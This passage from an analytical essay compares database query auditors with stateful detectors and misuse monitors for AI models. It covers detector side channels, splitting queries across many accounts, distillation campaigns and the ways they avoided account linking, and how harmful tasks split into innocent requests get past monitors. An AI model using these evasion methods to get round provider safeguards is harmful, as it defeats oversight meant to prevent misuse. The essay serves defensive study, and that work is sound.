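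The shared store also brings back the problem of the exhausted database. If two newspapers upload the same press photograph, the detector refuses the second upload. A malicious customer could cause refusals deliberately by uploading a shop's product pictures just before the shop does. Returning the stored answer would help with identical files, but not with copies that are slightly cropped or saved at a different quality.

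### Finding out what somebody else sent

A refusal based on a shared store of past queries can also reveal another customer's query. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on Blacklight with small photographs from CIFAR-10. They first sent it 1,000 images to stand for other customers' queries. Then, acting as the attacker, they sent those images again along with 1,000 new ones. Blacklight refused every image from the first set and none from the second, so the attacker could tell exactly which images other customers had sent.

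This is the same leak as in the early database auditors, except that the protected data are now the other customers' inputs. The detector refuses the attacker's test query only if the store contains something close to his image. He therefore learns from a refusal that the store contains such an input, and from an answer that nobody has sent the image since the store was last cleared.

The perfect score depends on the detector rarely confusing unrelated pictures. The test made no errors on 1,000 unsubmitted images, but its true error rate could still be up to about 0.3%, and Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.37% for Blacklight on ImageNet. At that rate, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a picture is in the store can be 99.6% sure after a refusal. If he tries 1,000 pictures and only one is in the store, he should expect about four false matches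 along with the true one. The test is therefore much better for checking a specific suspicion than for searching through many pictures.

The attacker also needs a copy of the picture or a close match, and the refusal doesn't identify the earlier sender. But sometimes only one person could have sent it. An insurer that holds a client's photograph of a mole could submit it to a skin-cancer service and learn from a refusal that the client was already worried. The attacker gets only one reliable attempt between resets, because his own query is stored and could trigger a later refusal.

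In other systems, confirming guesses can be enough to reconstruct hidden data. Debenedetti and colleagues studied filters that stop a language model from reproducing any run of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) that appears in its training data. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to such a filter without training the model on them. Starting from the standard opening line of a key file, the attacker tried possible next tokens and kept those that the filter blocked. This recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries per key. Blacklight is harder to exploit this way because it refuses a query only when more than half of the image's fingerprint matches, so an attacker can't confirm a picture one small piece at a time.

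A refusal reveals nothing about other customers' queries only if the detector would have made the same decision whatever those customers had sent. The detector must therefore ignore their queries, as a per-account detector does, but then it can't notice that ten accounts belong to one attacker. The operator can't have both complete privacy between accounts and full resistance to Sybil attacks without some other way of knowing which accounts belong together.

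### Requiring a random number of matches

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they did not test. The detector could pick a random number *T* and refuse a query only when at least *T* earlier queries are similar to it, instead of refusing when just one is.

The randomness is essential. Suppose *T* is always 10 and the attacker keeps submitting the same picture. The detector first refuses his eleventh copy if nobody else has sent the picture, and his tenth if one other customer has. An attacker who knows *T* can therefore still tell the two cases apart with only a few more queries.

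Now suppose the detector draws *T* for each new picture, with every number from 1 to 10 equally likely, and keeps it for later copies. The first refusal then comes at one of these points:

| First refused copy | Chance if another customer sent the picture once | Chance if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 0% |
| Any particular one from the 2nd to the 10th | 10% | 10% |
| 11th | 0% | 10% |

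The attacker learns nothing from a first refusal anywhere from the second to the tenth copy, because it is equally likely in both cases. He learns the truth only one time in ten. But if the other customer sent five similar pictures, only half of the outcomes possible in each case are also possible in the other, so he learns the truth half the time.

The detector must not use one *T* for the whole service, because an attacker could then measure *T* with his own picture and use it to test the picture he cares about. Drawing a new *T* for every query is also risky, since each repeated query would give him a little more evidence.

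A more serious problem is that the attacker can test whether a picture is in the store without repeating it. In an attack on software that removes duplicates from training data, Debenedetti and colleagues created images that were all close to one target but not to each other. If the attacker can create such variants for the detector, each will match the target and nothing else. If the detector makes a separate random draw for each variant, it refuses each one 10% of the time when the target is in the store and never when it isn't. After 44 variants, the chance of at least one refusal is 99% if the target is stored. If the detector instead groups the variants around the stored target and counts them together, they reach the limit by the tenth variant at the latest. If the target isn't stored, nothing connects the variants and the detector never refuses them.

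The random threshold also weakens the defence. When the detector needs only one match, it answers one query from a series of similar ones. With *T* between 1 and 10, it answers 5.5 on average. A series of three, which was sometimes enough for the Square Attack against PIHA, would get through 80% of the time. In return, customers get moderate privacy against a simple test and little against a careful one.

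### Detectors of model copying

The same choice arises when an attacker wants to copy a model by training his own on its answers. Developers of language models call this kind of training distillation, and also use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Research detectors for model copying look for inputs that are very similar to one another or for a run of inputs unlike those customers normally send. Debenedetti and colleagues found that none of the published methods combined queries from different accounts, so an attacker could evade all of them by spreading his queries across accounts. SEAT makes him open more accounts, but he can still evade it this way. If the methods kept one log for all accounts, customers could test whether others had sent a given query, as they can with Blacklight.

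A service for detecting machine-written text can leak information in a similar way. One proposed method is to store everything a language model writes and let people check whether a given text resembles anything stored. A teacher could use this to check an essay, but an employer could also use it to check whether an employee wrote a complaint with the model's help. The answer would reveal another user's activity even if the service never refused a query.

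Copying a large language model's abilities may take millions of queries, while an adaptive search for an adversarial example can succeed with a few hundred. The copying queries need not resemble one another, which makes each one harder to judge, but their number makes the whole operation much harder to hide.

### How providers link accounts

In practice, companies try to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes doing this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

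Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It used network addresses and request metadata to trace the campaigns to particular companies. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

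The content of the prompts was also informative, but only when many prompts were considered together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. An ordinary customer might send this, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that gets banned. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If the accounts in such a network are linked, those customers may lose access because of what someone else did through the same reseller.

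In a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic later accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A per-account limit low enough to stop this would have inconvenienced many honest customers.

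Linking accounts should work better against copying a model than against searching for adversarial examples. Suppose the company identifies 99% of a copier's 25,000 accounts, and the remaining 250 each continue to make 26 exchanges a day. Collecting 28.8 million exchanges would take them about 12 years. The copier could open more accounts or use each one more heavily, but either would make the copier easier to notice. An attacker searching for adversarial examples needs at most 21 accounts to get past a per-account detector, so 250 would be more than enough.

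Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google also said in February 2026 that they had been targets of distillation, and that Google cited one attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. Just Security dates the concern to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

In April 2026, the White House accused foreign companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes White House official Michael Kratsios, who argued that the abilities of models built this way might not last as detection improves. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began that same month and was larger than the three earlier ones combined. This suggests that detection had not yet deterred such campaigns, although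 a company will also find larger campaigns as it gets better at linking accounts.

### The US advisory and China's response

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that the companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness" and call distillation the core of their development strategy.

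Much of the advisory describes how the companies allegedly kept their accounts from being linked. The agencies say the companies spread requests over several providers, used intermediaries that hide who is asking, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reports a similar rejection from the foreign ministry in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded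 accusations and smears*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic and the American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to fraudulent accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of use, which the commerce ministry does not address in its statement, as Xinhua reports it.

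NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see so they can find campaigns spread over several services. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would produce. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies. If companies exchange only payment details and network addresses, a refusal reveals little about what other customers wrote. If they also pool prompts and refuse new ones that look similar, a customer of one company could use refusals to test what another company's customers have asked.

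The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data they collect are less useful. The Next Web points out that any ordinary customer wrongly flagged as a distiller then gets worse answers and has no way to know.

A large-scale copier can detect altered answers more easily than a small customer can, and the agencies say that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of one kind of question right, and the altered answers lower this to 85%. A copier who mixes in 1,000 questions with known answers would expect about 850 correct answers instead of 900, a drop far too big to be chance. He can then treat the drop as a refusal and move to other accounts. A customer who asks twenty questions would get about 17 correct answers instead of 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

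## Whether the database guarantee carries over to models

A copier who notices that his answers have got worse and moves to new accounts is learning from the provider's defence. Questioners did much the same with the early database auditors when they worked out why an auditor had refused a query. The precedent suggests a general argument against refusing queries because of earlier ones:

1. If a refusal depends on something hidden, it reveals something about it.
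2. A stateful detector's refusals depend on a hidden threshold, a hidden way of comparing inputs and a hidden store of past queries.
3. What the refusals reveal helps the attacker.
4. So an attacker who adapts can defeat any defence that refuses queries because of past ones.

This conclusion is too broad. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs refuses service because of earlier queries, and its rule is public. Yet if the owner chose four digits at random, a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting the money, however he adapts his guesses. Each rejected PIN reveals only that one of the 10,000 possible numbers is wrong. Whether the precedent applies to detectors therefore depends on how much their refusals reveal and what an attacker can do with that information.

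### How much a refusal reveals

A refusal reveals something about what it depends on only if its probability differs between the cases the attacker considers possible. Suppose he knows that a detector's threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and he sends an exact copy of a stored image. The detector would refuse the copy at any threshold in that range, so the refusal tells him nothing more about the threshold.

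Even then, the leak may be too small to use. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, describe attacks on language models as attempts to infer a hidden property from the model's replies, and attacks on detectors fit the same description. A response with probability *p* conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits. If the attacker expects a refusal half the time, each response conveys one bit, and he needs at least ten responses to find the threshold to within one part in 1,024. If he expects a refusal only 1% of the time, a response conveys about 0.08 bits on average, and he needs more than 120 responses.

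A rare refusal reveals a lot, which is partly why the early auditors failed so badly. If the three bonuses that add up to 15 are each a whole number of thousands, there are 136 ways to divide the total among the three people, and the auditor refuses to give the largest bonus in only one of them. If all 136 are equally likely, the refusal conveys log₂ 136 ≈ 7.1 bits, which is everything the questioner didn't know.

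A detector's threshold is a secret of only about ten bits, so an attacker can find it quickly. The secret values that Blacklight mixes into its hashes can be as long as the operator likes, and its refusals give the attacker no practical way to work them out. But the attacker doesn't need them if he knows how different his queries have to be. The cost of the extra queries isn't much of an obstacle either, since Feng put it at under a dollar for an attack on small images.

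So the objection that the leak is too small holds for long keys but not for thresholds. A more important difference from databases is that the early auditors' refusals disclosed the salaries themselves, while a detector's refusals disclose its threshold. The operator has reason to protect the threshold only if knowing it helps someone find an adversarial example.

### A detector published in full

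An operator could stop the leak by publishing the whole detector. For Chen and colleagues' design, that means publishing the encoder, the number of neighbours and the threshold. This design compares each query only with earlier ones from the same account, so the user already knows what is in the store. He can therefore run his own copy of the detector and predict every decision. This makes the rule simulatable, so by the argument of Kenthapadi and colleagues he learns nothing new from a refusal.

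The second premise of the argument from precedent is false for this detector, so the argument no longer applies. But the attacker is better off than before. He used to need queries, and perhaps accounts, to measure the threshold. Now he can test each planned query on his own copy and send only those that will pass.

A toy example shows what the attacker can achieve with the permitted queries. An input consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier labels it "dog" if the first number is below a hidden border and "cat" otherwise, and it ignores the second number. The attacker wants to locate the border precisely, because the smallest change that turns a "dog" input into a "cat" moves it just past the border. The detector refuses any input that is less than 0.01 from an earlier one.

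Suppose he changes only the first number. He sends 0 and 1, then keeps trying the midpoint of the remaining range. Six midpoints narrow the range to 1/64, or about 0.016. The detector would refuse the next midpoint because it is about 0.008 from an earlier query. He can never narrow the range to less than 0.01, because both ends are queries the detector allowed and so must be at least 0.01 apart. The rule is therefore sound if his goal is to locate the border more precisely than that.

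If he also raises the second number by 0.01 each time, every query is at least 0.01 from every other, so the detector allows them all. After twenty midpoints, he knows the border to within a millionth.

The detector fails because it measures how far apart the inputs are, while the harm depends on what the labels reveal about the border between classes. Real photographs have many features that a classifier largely ignores, and the attack that replaced the borders of photographs exploited them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that the candidates in a search are necessarily related to one another, but the queries need not be if the attacker can alter them in ways that don't affect the model. Hooda and colleagues proved limits on how reliably a detector can recognize similar inputs, but even a detector that recognized them perfectly would fail in the toy example.

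### Why databases can have both properties

The operator could repair the toy detector by making it ignore the second number too, but the detector's rule would then depend on what the classifier ignores. If he publishes the rule, he reveals this information about the classifier. If he keeps the rule secret, an attacker can send two inputs that differ only in the second number and infer from a refusal that the classifier ignores it. The repair therefore makes the detector sounder but less simulatable.

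An auditor of sums doesn't face this choice, because for unbounded salaries Audit Expert tests for the harm exactly, using only the groups the questioner chose.

Simulatability and soundness are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | Sound | Not sound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Audit Expert, against full disclosure of unbounded values; the cash machine, for a random PIN | A curator who answers everything; the published detector |
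| Not simulatable | An auditor that gives the largest of the three bonuses only if it is above 6, and allows for what its refusals reveal | The early auditors of maxima; detectors with a hidden threshold |

The auditor in the lower left leaks information but keeps track of the leak. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* takes the same approach. So simulatability isn't necessary for protecting a database. It isn't sufficient either, because a curator who answers every query is simulatable but doesn't protect the database.

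Knowing the rule therefore helps an attacker only if some permitted series of queries achieves the harm, because he can then look for that series. An unsound defence can still give him little help in finding one, as AdvQDet did until the changing-border attack.

### What a sound rule for a classifier would check

For a classifier, a sound rule would ensure that no permitted series of queries gives the attacker an adversarial example. The natural way to build such a rule is to copy the simulatable auditor. The defender would consider every model that fits the answers so far and refuse a query if any possible answer, combined with the earlier ones, would give the attacker an adversarial example.

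Without assumptions about the model, such a rule refuses every query. Suppose the attacker's first query is a slightly altered photograph of a dog. He can see that it shows a dog, so if the model answers "cat", he has an adversarial example. The rule must refuse the query because "cat" is a possible answer. A simulatable auditor that must prevent every full disclosure has the same problem with counts over yes/no data.

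Database researchers got around this by assuming a probability distribution and accepting a small chance δ of failure. An auditor for a classifier could do the same with a distribution over models. For each query, it would sample many models that fit the answers so far, work out how close each possible answer would bring the attacker to an adversarial example, and refuse if too many samples were unsafe. The auditor for sums already needs a great many samples per query, and here each sample would be a trained neural network instead of a list of numbers. The operator would also have to justify the distribution, which is much harder for neural networks than for salaries.

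If the operator can prove that the classifier correctly labels every image within ε of a photograph, that photograph has no adversarial examples. Every refusal rule is then sound for it, even one that answers every query, so the detector is unnecessary for that photograph.

### What the attacker already knows

No rule that looks for a pattern in past queries can catch an attacker who searches on a substitute model, so it is impossible to guarantee that the attacker will never succeed. At most, a rule can guarantee that his queries won't add much to what he could have done without them.

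Database guarantees have the same limitation, but it is explicit. Dobkin and colleagues included in theirs the number ℓ of values that the questioner knows at the start. If every query must cover at least 100 people, a questioner who already knows 99 salaries can learn another with a single query. The auditor's guarantee doesn't cover someone who knows that much. The belief-tracking rule in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* likewise protects a secret only from someone whose beliefs resemble the ones it models. The cash machine also depends on such an assumption, since a thief who knows the owner's birthday may need only one guess.

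How well a query limit protects a classifier depends on the attacker's prior knowledge. Suppose his best chance of success without any queries is *p*, and he then makes *T* queries, each with *L* possible responses. Without making the queries, he could have guessed all the responses and acted on them. His guess would have been right with probability at least 1/*L*ᵀ, so his chance of success with the real responses is at most *L*ᵀ × *p*. If *p* is one in a million, ten yes-or-no responses can raise it to at most about 0.1%, so a strict query limit gives real protection.

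For image classifiers, *p* is far larger than one in a million. Even after Chen and colleagues trained a model specifically to resist examples prepared on other models, about one in seven still caused a mistake. With *p* = 1/7, the limit exceeds 100% after three yes-or-no responses, so it no longer guarantees anything. Attackers may succeed much less often than the limit allows, but the operator can no longer rely on counting queries.

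For a classifier, the equivalent of ℓ would describe how good the attacker's substitute models are. This is harder to specify than a number of known salaries. It also changes whenever someone publishes a better model for the same task, because attackers can then use that model as a substitute, and an earlier guarantee may no longer cover them.

Research on language models has started to measure harm in this relative way. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the uplift from a well-guarded model as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with its help, minus the share he completes with only a weaker, unguarded model. To measure this, they needed questions that weak models get wrong and guarded models refuse. Only about 1% of the 4,800 questions they generated met their conditions. Many existing tests can't show any uplift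 because weak models already do well on them.

### Harmless answers that add up

With language models, the problem is again close to the original one in databases. A provider may want to withhold certain knowledge, and a user may be able to piece it together from answers that are each harmless on their own, as the two colleagues did with the professor's salary.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) draw this parallel in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Removing names from datasets failed to protect people because combinations of other attributes could still identify them. They argue that blocking individual harmful answers fails for a similar reason. In their tests on hazardous biology and chemistry, harmless-looking questions drew out more information on average than attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer, and triggered the safety filter less often. The difference in information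 was statistically significant in three of four comparisons.

They measure the leak by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the forbidden answer. If he gives it probability *p* before the exchange and *p′* afterwards, the leak is

*p′* × log(*p′*/*p*).

The factor *p′* is there because the logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% like a rise from 10% to 90%. With the factor included and natural logarithms, the first rise counts as 0.02 and the second as 1.98. Becoming more confident in a wrong but harmless answer doesn't count as a leak.

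A provider can then require that no single exchange leaks more than ε on average, for any question and for any attacker whose initial beliefs belong to a chosen family. Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* exchanges together leak at most

*k*ε + an extra term for the dependence between the answers.

The first part works like a privacy budget. The extra term is zero if knowing the forbidden answer would fix all the model's other answers or make them independent of one another. Otherwise it can be large, as in the professor's case. If salaries vary widely, neither the men's total nor the department's total alone reveals much about her salary, so ε could be small. But both totals include the same nine salaries, and knowing hers doesn't fix either total. Nearly all of the leak is therefore in the extra term, which a rule without memory can't account for.

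Differential privacy avoids this term because its definition covers everything an answer could reveal about a person, whatever else the questioner knows. Its privacy losses also add up when each query depends on earlier answers, while the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues applies to sets of questions chosen in advance.

They also give a mechanism that meets the requirement. It returns the model's answer with probability

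*t* = ε / (the largest average leak that any single question could cause),

or always, if this exceeds 1. The rest of the time it returns a safe response, such as an empty one. The probability is the same for every question, so an empty response reveals nothing.

Suppose the worst question leaks 1 unit and the provider wants 100 exchanges to leak no more than 1 unit in total. Even if the extra term is zero, ε must be 0.01, so the mechanism answers 1% of questions and honest users lose 99% of the model's usefulness.

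The protection is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits only the average leak. An attacker who asks the worst question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the full answer at least once, yet the guarantee still holds because the average leak is 0.63 units. To set *t*, the provider would also have to know the worst leak over all possible questions, which nobody can calculate for a large language model.

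Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism of this kind causes some loss of usefulness. An honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is different enough from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers make people more confident in harmless conclusions. For example, a chemistry student whose questions overlap with a poisoner's will get less help.

### Monitors that remember

Monitors in current research use another language model to classify whether a user's requests, or the answers, together amount to something harmful. They aren't designed to bound how much information the answers leak.

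Memory helps such a monitor. Brown and colleagues tested one that scores every prompt, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones, and has a model judge them together. They measured how often it ranks a random harmful user above a random innocent one, where guessing would get 50%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the figure rose from 71% when judging single prompts to 86% when judging each user's prompts together. With a smaller model trained on examples of the same attack, it rose only from 76% to 79%. The innocent users in this test asked parts of questions about biology and security that models normally answer, so ordinary customers might be easier to tell apart from attackers.

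*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a monitor that is closer to a database auditor, because it tracks which components of an attack a user has obtained instead of looking for suspicious requests. Experts first list the components each attack requires. After each conversation, a model checks which components the answers contained and adds them to the user's record. The monitor flags the user when the record contains a set fraction of the components for any one attack. Components stay in the record once added, so repeats and harmless conversations don't change it.

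In a test with 336 cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately. A third monitor, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across conversations, and only a little from the list of components.

The list plays the role that linear algebra plays for sums, but it is much less complete. Audit Expert detects every combination of totals that determines a salary, while Magnet detects only attacks that an expert has thought of. Magnet's threshold also depends on what users already know. Suppose an attack has five components and the monitor flags a user who has collected three. A user can then get two without being flagged. Those two are harmless if he has no others, but they complete the attack if he learned the other three from a textbook.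 The number of components a user already knows corresponds to ℓ, and the experts have to estimate it for each attack.

If a provider turned Magnet into an online auditor, the auditor would check each draft answer and withhold any that completed too much of the list. This would repeat the oldest mistake in auditing, since the decision would depend on the withheld answer. The user could infer from a refusal that the draft contained a missing component. To prevent that, the auditor would have to refuse every question that *might* produce a missing component, including many from honest users.

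### Refusing at the right moment

An online auditor has to act before the harmful answer goes out, but most tests of monitors count a warning as a success whenever it comes. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also measured timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including many in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. They counted a warning as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that carried out the overall goal. For split-up tasks, the median length of this period was ten messages.

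The table gives results for four monitors on the split-up tasks, with Gemma 4 as the judge. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of innocent transcripts, and each figure uses the threshold that gives the best result.

| What the monitor does | Attacks flagged at any point | Attacks flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the requests together | 96% | 17% |
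| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Has one model quote suspicious passages and another score them | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the badly timed warnings were too early. An early warning prevents the harm, but it stops a user who has not yet done anything wrong, often over a preparatory step that many honest users also take. The monitor that judged the requests together did better than the table suggests, because it often reacted to the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues also tested cases in which the agent was about to refuse by itself. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these cases.

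Allowing false alarms on 10% of innocent conversations is also a lenient standard. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches 95% of attacks will flag roughly a thousand innocent conversations for each attack it catches. A provider could use such a monitor to choose conversations for a closer check, but not to refuse requests automatically.

These results also don't show how well the monitors would work against someone determined to evade them. Pramod and colleagues say so, and Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who doesn't adapt and uses a single account. Brown and colleagues did test users who adapt to the monitor, and found that they can still raise its false positive rate considerably.

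### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence that isn't sound can still be useful if it makes attacks difficult enough. Chen and colleagues judged their detector this way from the start, by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. A detector that makes an attacker lose 300 accounts may be good enough, even though an auditor that released a salary after 300 attempts would have failed.

The operator can also make users solve a computing puzzle before they can read the model's prediction, as Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. Their system uses tools from differential privacy to measure how much each query reveals, and sets harder puzzles for users whose queries reveal more. This can multiply the computing effort needed to copy a model by up to 100, without changing the model or its answers. An innocent user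 whom the system misjudges waits longer but still gets the same answer.

The difficulty of the puzzle is itself a response that the user can observe. If the difficulty depends on something hidden in the model, it can reveal more than a refusal does, because it can take many values instead of two. A provider who adopts this scheme therefore has to check whether the user could have calculated the difficulty himself, which is the test Kenthapadi and colleagues applied to refusals.

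Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on what the attack is worth. If a spammer needs a new adversarial image for every message and earns a few cents from each, an extra dollar per image makes the spam unprofitable. The same dollar is unlikely to deter someone who needs a single image to get past an identity check. Adaptive attackers have also kept the added cost low so far, at least against detectors that only compare inputs.

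A detector helps most when it stops attacks that another defence misses, as it does when combined with training against transferred examples. How much a second defence adds depends on whether the same attackers beat both. Suppose one defence stops 60% of attackers and the other stops 80%. If they fail independently, 8% of attackers get through. If everyone who beats the stronger defence also beats the weaker one, 20% get through, the same as with the stronger defence alone.

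Making attacks harder is a suitable defence against harms that an attacker has to repeat or that the operator can undo. An operator who discovers an adversarial example can often block it or retrain the model, and someone copying a model who loses half their accounts ends up with less data. But nobody can make a salary secret again once a colleague has worked it out, and a provider can't take back a language model's answer that completes a set of dangerous instructions. For the most serious misuse, then, a defence that only makes success harder leaves the provider in a much weaker position than a sound auditor would.
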